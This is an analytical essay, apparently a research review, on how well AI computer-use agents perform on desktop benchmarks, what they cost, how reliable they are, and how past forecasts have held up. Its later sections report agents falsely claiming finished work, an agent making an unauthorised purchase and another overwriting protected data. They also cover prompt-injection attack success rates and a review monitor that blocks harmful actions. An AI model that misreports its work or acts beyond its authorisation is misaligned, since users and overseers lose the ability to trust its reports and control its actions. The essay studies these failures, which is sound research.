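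Correctness had the most influence on which agent people preferred, but other qualities mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet despite being correct very slightly less often, and their ratings imply that it would win about 54% of votes between them. Users liked agents that planned sensibly, recovered from their own mistakes and asked a question when the request was unclear, even if they didn't completely finish the job. An employer would value the same things in a new employee, but scoring only the final file gives no credit for them.

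These agents are from 2025, and newer ones would surely do better. Nobody had people attempt the same requests, so there is no human score to compare with the 52%. The users also judged from a recording, soon after the work was done. Someone watching an agent fill in an invoice may well miss a wrong total that an employer would hear about when the customer complained.

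## How close are current models to human level?

On short desktop tasks, the best agents now score about 15 points higher than the students, who scored 72.4%. But in every result published so far, they complete fewer than half of the jobs that would take a skilled person an hour or two. Either figure alone is very misleading about how close the models are to human level.

### Short tasks, from 12% to 88%

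Scores on OSWorld rose quickly for two years, with one change of test along the way.

| When | Model or agent | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original paper | 12.2% | Original |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | Original |
| January 2025 | The model behind Operator | 38.1% | Original |
| July 2025 | CoAct-1 | 60.8% | OSWorld-Verified |
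| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | OSWorld-Verified |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | OSWorld-Verified |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | OSWorld-Verified |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | OSWorld-Verified |
| August 2026 | Qwen-CUA-Max | 87.6% | OSWorld-Verified |

Some of the jump from 38.1% to 60.8% may come from the switch to the repaired test rather than from better agents. Scores also depend on the harness. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a collection of published results, lists GPT-5.2 at 8.6% and GPT-5.4 at 75%. Whoever tested GPT-5.2 probably used a harness that didn't suit it, since OpenAI can't have improved its models that much in a few months.

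It's hard to say exactly when agents passed the human baseline. Simular's agent in December 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (72.5%) were practically level with it. GPT-5.4 had a clearer lead in March 2026, of about nine tasks out of 361. That lead is weak evidence for the claim by Future Humanism (2026), a blog, that the model's release was the moment when AI agents "became a practical workforce".

Progress on this test has since slowed. According to a comparison in R&D World (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0%, slightly less than the 85.4% of an earlier preview model from Anthropic. Little room for improvement remains, and errors in the test put some of it out of reach. Dong and colleagues' audit suggests that faulty checkers and broken tasks cause about one in six recorded failures, which would account for roughly two of the 12 points Qwen-CUA-Max missed. A difference of a point or two between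 the leading models is now very weak evidence of which is better.

### Jobs that take an hour and a half

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because the short tasks in the original OSWorld no longer showed what agents couldn't do. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original tasks. When Claude Opus 4.7 took actions one at a time, it averaged 318 per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark.

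In one task, the agent has to claim an employee's travel expenses through a clumsy company portal. It reads the account codes in a policy guide, finds the receipts in a mailbox and matches them with charges in a bank account. The instruction doesn't include the employee's details, so the agent has to look them up in an earlier claim. A new email can arrive mid-task and change what the agent should do. If the evidence is incomplete or inconsistent, it should ask the user before submitting the claim.

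To make the benchmark repeatable, XLANG Lab built 31 imitation websites, including a bank, a mailbox and a team chat. Another model plays the user and answers the agent's questions using a fixed set of facts. When the agent stops, the benchmark applies an average of 27 checks to the final state of the machine. Most of the checks are ordinary programs, and AI judges decide only 11.5% of the total score.

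The tasks are realistic, but most were not created by professionals in the relevant field. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, trained annotators produced about 90% of them after learning the field from tutorials, manuals and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners gave good tasks but cost too much to do often. Two other people then worked through each task to confirm that it was possible, but this didn't measure how often a competent person gets everything right on a first attempt. The benchmark therefore has a human completion time but no human score like the students' 72.4%. People might not score 100%, since they also make mistakes such as forgetting a receipt.

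Claude Opus 4.8 did best in XLANG Lab's tests, completing 20.6% of the tasks in full, with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. Similar models completed around 80% of the tasks on the original test.

Part of this drop comes from the number of checks. If a task had 27 independent checks, an agent would need a 97.5% chance of passing each one to finish half its tasks. But most of Claude's failures weren't near misses. Its partial score includes full marks for the tasks it finished, so it averaged only about 43% on the remaining 79.4%.

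Models did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed at least 20% of the shortest tasks, but no model in that comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take people between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. Partial scores fell much less, so the agents still did useful work on the long tasks.

Models that used more tokens scored higher, but with diminishing returns. GPT-5.5 reached 13% with about 37,000 tokens per task, and raising its limit from 150 steps to 500 didn't change its score. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 18.2% with about 150,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 20.6% with about 224,000. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra tokens, but it suggests that the June models couldn't have finished most of these tasks just by thinking for longer.

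### What went wrong

XLANG Lab read through the agents' attempts and found that most failures came from losing track of the task, and few from being unable to click a button or write a script.

In one purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to continue with their existing plan. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one person's approval of a Salesforce purchase. A reviewer would have had to send either version back.

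Agents also lost instructions given at the start, such as a file format or a rule for naming files. They kept details they found early on only in their running notes, and no longer had them when they needed them two hundred steps later. When applying for a US student visa form, the weaker agents lacked evidence of the student's finances and submitted the application without it, though they could have asked the user.

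The agents also did little to catch their own mistakes. Across all the models, noticing and repairing mistakes took up less than 7% of the agents' activity. They failed at least four tasks in five, so the figure probably isn't low because they had little to repair. On the expense claim, an agent read the rules and compared the bank charges, but submitted the report with wrong fields and missing documents.

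Agents also struggled with specialised files. When asked to rebuild a support bracket from an engineering drawing, they read the dimensions and produced a part that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. This is closer to a lack of trade knowledge than to forgetfulness, and a person without engineering training would probably have failed too.

XLANG Lab labelled the difficulties in each task and judged whether an agent had reached each one and failed because of it, which is better than guessing the cause of failure from the final score. Forty-three tasks require the agent to work out something nobody has stated, and 43, including some of the same tasks, require it to keep track of many items. Only ten tasks change while the agent is working, and only six require it to ask the user a question. The finding that agents lose hidden information is therefore fairly solid, but the finding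 that they guess instead of asking comes from a handful of cases, with one run per model.

These look like the mistakes of a quick but careless new employee, rather than failures to read the screen. XLANG Lab concluded that further progress would depend less on larger models or longer attempts than on better memory, attention to changes and self-correction. That would count against Amodei's forecast if those abilities needed a new technique. But larger models and more practice could improve them, and scores have risen a great deal since June.

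### The scores since June

As of September, when Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) was last updated, XLANG Lab's official leaderboard hadn't changed since 25 June, so most later results come from the companies that make the models. Steel's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, a public tracker, lists who ran each test and how. The table shows the highest binary scores on Steel's leaderboard, with the two June results for comparison.

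| System | Binary score | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab |

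The 41.7% score is the highest, but Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading, so it may not be comparable with the rest. The next highest is Meta's 32.0%, or about 35 of the 108 tasks. I'd put most weight on the 31.4% for Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic didn't run that test. Snorkel AI (2026) isn't fully independent, though, since it supported the benchmark's development with a grant. A new release of the benchmark in August also changed some tasks and their grading.

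Even so, the improvement is too large and widespread for grading to explain. Moonshot AI's Kimi models rose from a partial score of 22.1% in June to 58.3% by September. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.6%, and the later Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.0%. The best partial score rose by 23 points over the summer. If we leave out Anthropic's modified run, the rise is 16 points using Claude Opus 5's 70.6% in Anthropic's own tests, or 18 using Simular's 73.0%. The companies don't publish enough about their training to show whether the gains came from bigger models, more practice on long tasks or better harnesses.

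OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, so it should be compared with Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%. Comparing it with Claude's 20.6% success rate would wrongly suggest that OpenAI more than tripled the success rate in ten weeks. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without internet access.

The smaller set of tasks probably makes little difference. Claude Opus 5 scores 70.2% on the offline tasks and 70.6% on the full benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% and about 63%. The type of score matters far more. The systems in the table with partial scores of 67% to 78% completed between 28% and 42% of the tasks in full, so GPT-6 Astra's binary score, which OpenAI hasn't published, is probably in that range. The range is wide because a higher partial score doesn't always mean more completed tasks. Simular's Sai, for example, has a higher partial score than Claude Opus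 5 but finishes fewer tasks.

The same limits apply to Google's newest result, a partial score of 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on the offline tasks, from the best of three runs. In late November, Steel's leaderboard had no entry for either of the newest flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI promises better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and both models do well on broader tests of office work, so they would probably improve on these scores.

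### Forty minutes a task

GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median for people is about 96 minutes. Astra's figure is an average from a simulation on some of the tasks, while the human figure is a median across all of them, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But Astra seems to reach the end of a task faster than a skilled person.

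Astra can reach the end of a task without fully completing it. If it fully completes a third of the tasks, it spends two hours for each one it completes, which is longer than the person takes. The extra time matters little if Astra works overnight, but it matters more if someone is waiting for the result and then has to check whether the task was completed.

Costs can be compared in the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt in XLANG Lab's tests, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt, or $196 per completed task. A person would cost $48 at the wage of $30 an hour assumed earlier. The June models therefore cost more than four times as much as a person per completed task, but costs soon fell. Simular says that Sai costs $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. StateAct, the harness that looks at files before screens, cost $7.80 per attempt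 with Claude Opus 4.8, or about $29 per completed task.

So an agent can already cost less than a person per finished job, if we leave out the cost of checking its work. If a person needs twenty minutes to check each attempt and the agent succeeds on 27% of them, checking adds about $37 to the cost of each success, which wipes out StateAct's advantage. Somebody also still has to do the failed jobs.

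### Broader tests of office work

Several newer benchmarks test professional work in general, and companies often quote them alongside computer-use scores. They are more useful for judging whether an agent could do a job than whether it can use a computer through its screen.

Agents' Last Exam has over a thousand tasks from experts in 55 professional fields. Dong and colleagues report that agents work in real software on Windows and Linux, through both the screen and a command line, and that graders compare the agents' output files with hidden reference answers. AutomationBench tests agents on business workflows.

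| Model | Agents' Last Exam | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 64.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 59% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% | 17.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 31.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 53.9% |

The two approximate figures are inferred from score differences, and are correct only if GPT-6 Astra's earlier score still stands. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra* (Riley, 2026) reports only that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison with Claude is also a little uneven. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Claude's result leaves out nine tasks on which a different model had replaced Claude.

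Agents' Last Exam uses real software, but it is a weak test of screen use. XLANG Lab found that only 34% of its public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool. If the full set is similar, an agent could fail every task of this kind and still score up to 66%, more than any model has scored so far. The leading models presumably pass some of these tasks, but the total score doesn't show how many. The Veritas audit also found faults in the benchmark's checkers. Difficulty varies a lot too. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier* reports that the model failed every task in the top tier but scored respectably elsewhere.

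Scores on AutomationBench have risen much faster. Claude Fable 5 scored 17.4%, its successor 31.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, 51.4%. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, points out that Anthropic measured the newest figures itself, though it published a table in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats its model on this test. OpenAI groups AutomationBench with its tests of professional work rather than computer use, so rising scores are better evidence that models are improving at following a business process than at clicking.

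The same table includes results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on real freelance jobs. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% only two months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, takes this gain alone as proof that the model can do previously impossible things. The index measures something closer to what an employer would want to know than OSWorld does. But freelance jobs call for a finished product, which an agent can often make with code, so the gain may not reflect better use of graphical interfaces.

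Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and in October 2026 reported a score of 65% of the items in its grading rubrics, which is effectively another partial score. On OSWorld 2.0, a similar partial score corresponds to finishing about a third of the tasks, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio for a research organisation's work.

OpenAI evidently thinks its models still need work on business software. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes how OpenAI is working with Ironclad, which makes contract-management software, to turn real contracting work into training tasks. The aim is for models to learn a company's rules, carry out long workflows and check the result against the original request. XLANG Lab found models weak in similar areas, and OpenAI is trying to fix this with more training tasks, not a new method. If this works, it will be good evidence for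 Amodei's view, but progress will be slow if every kind of business software needs a partner like Ironclad.

### How the forecasts have done

Amodei had expected very reliable agents, scoring 80 to 90%, by about November 2025. At that time, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 66.3% on OSWorld-Verified. Models passed 80% in the first half of 2026, so for short tasks he was right about the level but roughly six months too early. On OSWorld 2.0, no model has come near completing 80% of tasks in full.

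*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by the middle of that year. The best system had 60.8% in July, and agents passed 65% before the end of the year. Missing by a few months is impressive given that Operator had 38.1% when the forecasters made their prediction, although the repaired test may have helped them a little.

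Patel bet against reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away. Nobody defined "reliable", so the bet may never be settled to everyone's satisfaction. His case is weak if the word means completing short tasks in common programs. But he will win if it means doing an afternoon's work that nobody has to check, because agents now finish perhaps two in five such jobs and would have to finish nearly all of them by New Year.

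He also gave even odds that by 2028 an agent could do a small company's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. That forecast is still open, and recent evidence covers only parts of the task. The demonstrations OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra include filling in a Form 1040, the standard US personal tax return, but that is only the last step of the job, and the return is for a person rather than a company. Basis, an accounting start-up that tested GPT-6.2 Astra, says its average time for long accounting jobs fell by half, but that figure measures only speed.

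The length of the job is a bigger obstacle. In June the tested models completed none of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people more than 163 minutes, and a working week is about 15 times as long. But the best binary scores have risen by at least half since then, and there is still a good deal of time before Patel's date. Even odds still seem reasonable, or perhaps slightly pessimistic.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of World of Bits and a founding member of OpenAI, gave the longest estimate. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he said it would take about a decade to get agents that could work like an employee or an intern. Among other things, he said, they couldn't use computers well or remember what people told them. His forecast can't be settled before the mid-2030s, but computer use improved much faster in the first year than a decade-long effort would suggest, with the best scores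 on short tasks rising from the low 60s or 70s to the high 80s. Each OSWorld 2.0 task starts on a freshly prepared machine, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent remembers anything from one expense claim to the next.

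## Can the models be relied on?

How much checking an agent's work needs depends on how it fails as well as how often. Suppose an agent files expense claims and gets nine in ten right. If it returns the tenth with a note about a missing receipt, its manager only has to deal with that one. If it submits the tenth with a wrong total and reports it as finished, the manager has to check all ten.

A reliable agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, recognises when its work is unfinished and does no damage. It also keeps to the user's request when content on the screen is designed to redirect it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar list from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but leaves out deliberate attacks. The paper argues that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as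 an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable when it works alone.

### How small errors add up

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 74% chance of completing a 30-step task without an error. That is about the average task length in the original OSWorld. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are much longer. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps on them, and over that many steps the same agent would have about a 4% chance of making no errors. At 500 steps, the most the benchmark allows, its chance would be under 1%.

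To finish 95% of 318-step tasks, an agent must get each step right 99.984% of the time (0.95^(1/318)), or make about 1.6 errors per 10,000 steps. The best models in June finished about a fifth of these tasks. The same calculation gives them about 50 errors per 10,000 steps, so they would have to cut their error rate by a factor of about 30.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task. The second assumption is too strict. If a click lands on B8 instead of B7, the next screenshot shows the wrong cell selected, and the agent can click again. Only errors the agent never repairs count towards the 1.6. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs nine errors in ten would finish 73% of 318-step tasks instead of 4%. To finish 95%, it would have to repair about 98.4% of its errors. The June models made few repairs, so they had a lot of room to improve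 by repairing more.

The assumption of independent errors is harder to test, and researchers have argued about it since 2025.

### Is there a constant failure rate?

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to METR's data, which come mostly from software and research tasks. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in the time a person would need:

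chance of success = 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

As in METR's curve, *t* is the person's time for the task and *h* is the agent's time horizon. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Ord found that this fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. The model makes high reliability look expensive:

| Success rate required | Longest task, as a fraction of the 50% horizon | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
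|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1 year |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2 years |
| 99% | 1/70 | 4 years |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 6 years |

The delays assume that horizons double every seven months, as METR had estimated. Ord left open whether the model holds for other kinds of task. If it held for computer use, agents in June, with a horizon of roughly ten minutes, would have been 99% reliable only on jobs that take a person about nine seconds.

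Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord's paper gives 6%, apparently by mistake), but they succeeded on more than 20%. However, the data pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person's failure rate were constant.

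In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that AI agents fail at a constant rate during a task, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task, and for every model the rate seemed to fall as the task went on. Newer models failed less often at every stage, but the shape of the curve had hardly changed over the years.

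A falling failure rate helps on long tasks but hurts on short ones, because more of the failures come early. With the typical shape Hamilton found, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 under a constant rate. METR's curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

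Even the fall in the failure rate may be an illusion. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks in a test have a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half have a 10% risk. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, nearly all the attempts that haven't failed are on easy tasks, so the average has dropped to 1.5%, although the risk for each kind of task hasn't changed.

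Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help tell the two explanations apart. A reanalysis of METR's repeated runs in the same paper found no evidence of a falling rate, and for several of the strongest models it pointed to a rising one. But this interpretation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. In an experiment with text puzzles, the open model gpt-oss-20b did about 31 points worse on the same first 48 steps when the puzzle required 96 steps instead of 48. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for about half of the drop. An agent with a long brief and hundreds of screenshots could well have the same trouble, though the puzzles didn't involve a screen.

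Other tests give mixed evidence on how success falls as tasks get longer. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers 10,664 runs, a constant failure rate per step gave the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success tended to hold up until the task reached a certain length and then drop sharply. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, instead of treating the task as a chain of steps that can each fail. This explains METR's data about as well.

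Nobody can therefore use the length of task that agents complete half the time to calculate when they will be 99% reliable. It is safer to run the same tasks many times and count how often the agents succeed.

### Succeeding every time

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts and tries every task eight times. If its failures are random, it has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding on all eight attempts at a given task. If it always fails the same tenth of the tasks, it succeeds on all eight attempts at the other 90%. The second agent is much easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

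Pass^*k* is the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed. Researchers estimate the chance of this for each task, then average over all the tasks. For a task with *c* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to pick *k* successes divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* attempts. With eight successes in ten attempts, there are 56 ways to pick three successes and 120 ways to pick any three attempts, so the estimated chance of three successes in a row is 47%.

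Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, did this for OSWorld. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of the tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. On roughly two tasks in five, then, it could do the job but not dependably. They also ran three models three times each:

| Model | Average success | Success on all three attempts | All three, if failures were random |
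|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

The last column is the cube of the average. The real figures are far higher, so failures fall heavily on the same tasks.

Some of the remaining inconsistency came from vague instructions, which an agent could reasonably interpret differently on each attempt. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues spelled out what the checking script required, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed on all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Real users have no checking script to consult, but they can clarify what they want if the agent asks.

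Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's score from 61.2% to 55.7%. Removing the randomness from word choice helped two small models and made a third worse. Plans drawn from earlier attempts raised GPT-5's score further, from 57.6% to 65.1%, but didn't help Claude.

A model's average score can stay the same even when its results on many individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 short tasks in each of two runs, but about 48 tasks (17.3%) passed in one run and failed in the other. On the professional desktop tasks in *DeskCraft* (2026), Kimi-K2.6 passed 28.7% with one attempt and 45.6% when the best of six attempts counted.

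The largest test of current models has them use software tools instead of the screen. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt 507 business tasks 20 times each. The tasks included refunding part of an order and changing a hotel booking. A model failed if it altered any record it shouldn't have.

| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 attempts |
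|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5's average success rate is about nine points higher than Kimi-K3's, but it succeeds on every attempt at 2.7 times as many tasks. A company comparing them by average success rate would badly underestimate the difference in reliability. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, so it is capable of doing most of them.

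### Fifty-two office tasks

The newest evidence on how well models use the screen itself is also the most encouraging. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* on 8 December 2026. It covers 52 tasks in the browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, each with a short brief and some files to edit. The agent gets only screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. It has no accessibility tree or direct access to the files. It couldn't read a spreadsheet from the page source either, because Office draws much of its interface as a picture. These restrictions rule out most of the shortcuts that make OSWorld scores hard to interpret. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

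GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. They lost most of those missing points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% and the other three scored at least 99.5%. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but couldn't find fair ones that separated the top models on browser use.

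Five models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Most of the tasks allow 120 turns, so these models must either make very few such mistakes or correct nearly all of them. For work of this length, that is good evidence against the argument that small errors compound into failure.

Misread values caused most of the remaining losses. Reading errors accounted for 48% to 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. An agent that reads 1,520 as 1,580 will get the sheet wrong even if it clicks the right cell, types without mistakes and saves the file.

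In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The agents' instructions told them to finish once they believed the work was complete. They weren't necessarily being dishonest, since an agent that has misread a number may have no sign that anything is wrong. But finding such an error takes the user a lot of work, because they have to check the numbers against the source.

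Artificial Analysis also measured how often models repeated the same failures. For GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. The company concludes that retries don't help much. That seems too strong, because the rest of the losses were on items that the model got right at least once. But a retry only helps if there is a way to identify the better attempt, and the agent's own report is usually not enough.

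Finally, the company gave the models the same tasks with code tools and no browser. The top models scored two to three points higher this way, at a third to a half of the cost. GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.087 per attempt with code and $0.17 in the browser, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a separate set of 25 longer banking tasks, using code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna. So agents can now do this work dependably through the screen, but a company with access to the files has little reason to have them do it that way.

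It is fair to call tasks solved when they have a clear brief, a definite answer and files that stay the same while the agent works. The hours-long jobs in OSWorld 2.0 are not solved, since even in the best published results agents leave more than half of them unfinished.

### When an agent says it has finished

*CURA* (2026) compares two agents' statements about their own work on 361 OSWorld tasks. One used Qwen3.7-Plus, and the other was the much smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

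| | Qwen3.7-Plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 290 | 113 |
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| False claims of completion | 64 | 118 |
| Admissions of failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent's claims were true 81% of the time and the weaker agent's 45%, so a user could trust the stronger one more. But the stronger agent reported 64 of its 71 failed tasks as successes, while the weaker agent reported fewer than half of its failures that way. *CURA* concludes that greater capability improved the agents' work but removed their willingness to report trouble. A comparison of two models with different training can't establish that, but it shows that a higher score doesn't guarantee more honest reports.

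The problem extends beyond screen use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which agents left a requested review incomplete. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and disclosed it in only about one in five.

The same paper suggests that training may be responsible. If a grader prefers reports that sound complete, an agent that admits its work is unfinished gets a lower reward than one that hides it. The paper didn't test this, though OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model.

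When reinforcement learning on desktops rewards only the final state of the computer, a failed attempt usually gets no reward, whether or not the agent admits the failure. More of this training could therefore raise the success rate without making the agent's reports of its results more accurate. Developers could use the same method to reward accurate reports too, but they would have to add that reward deliberately.

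OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made misleading claims about its own capabilities in 4.2% of cases in an internal test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test doesn't measure whether the model notices errors such as a wrong total in a spreadsheet.

### Side effects

An agent can complete a task and still do harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator made a purchase its user hadn't authorised, without asking for confirmation. A checker that looked only for the item in the order history would have counted the purchase as a success.

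OpenAI tests for such damage with an internal benchmark of computer-use tasks, which it chose because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Without extra protection | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The rate fell sharply between two OpenAI models, from 22.0% to 2.4%, and Claude's rate roughly halved between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Comparisons between the companies are less certain because OpenAI ran the test itself with a simplified harness, and each company's safeguards and screen tools differ.

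At 2.4%, an agent that did 50 jobs a day would cause a problem about once a day. Ordinary office work should be much safer, since OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke problems, but the company hasn't published a rate for ordinary work.

The right-hand column shows the results with a separate system that reviews the agent's actions and can block them. This system cut the older model's rate from 22.0% to 4.3%, a drop about nine-tenths as large as the one that came with the new model. Employers don't have to wait for a model that never makes a harmful choice, just as they don't rely on every clerk to be trustworthy with payments. But they would then be relying on the model and its safeguards together, which supports a weaker claim than Amodei's.

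### Hostile content on the screen

An agent that reads email and web pages will sometimes encounter text written to make it act against its user. RedTeamCUA measures how often such attacks succeed. *Qwen-CUA* reports a success rate of 36.6% against the general model Qwen3.7 and 16.4% against Qwen-CUA. Qwen-CUA also completed more of its assigned tasks during the attacks, so it didn't become safer simply by doing less.

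Qwen-CUA's training combined demonstrations and practice, so it's impossible to say which part caused the improvement. About one in six attacks (16.4%) still succeeded. An average rate is less reassuring for attacks than for ordinary mistakes, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent with access to a company's bank account would need a far lower rate, or a person to approve every payment.

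### Has reliability kept up with average success?

Among the researchers covered here, only Rabanser and colleagues tracked several kinds of reliability over a long period. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of customer service tasks, and ran every task five times. The agents used tools and browsed the web but did not control a desktop.

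Overall reliability improved only a little in those two years, while average success improved much more. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better. But they were hardly more consistent from one attempt to the next. On the research tasks, some of the latest models were worse than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures.

The finding on consistency needs some care because the measure can hide progress. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that fails all five attempts scores 1, the same as a model that passes all five, while a model that passes four scores only 0.36. This is the right way to measure whether a user can predict the outcome, but a model that improves from never completing a task to usually completing it gets a lower score, even though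 an employer would welcome the improvement.

The models look more reliable when judged by the share of tasks they complete on every attempt. Better models succeed on all attempts at more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.2% of OSWorld's tasks in all three attempts, more than the 57.6% that GPT-5 averaged on single attempts. The contrast between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 also suggests that some developers have made success much more repeatable than others have.

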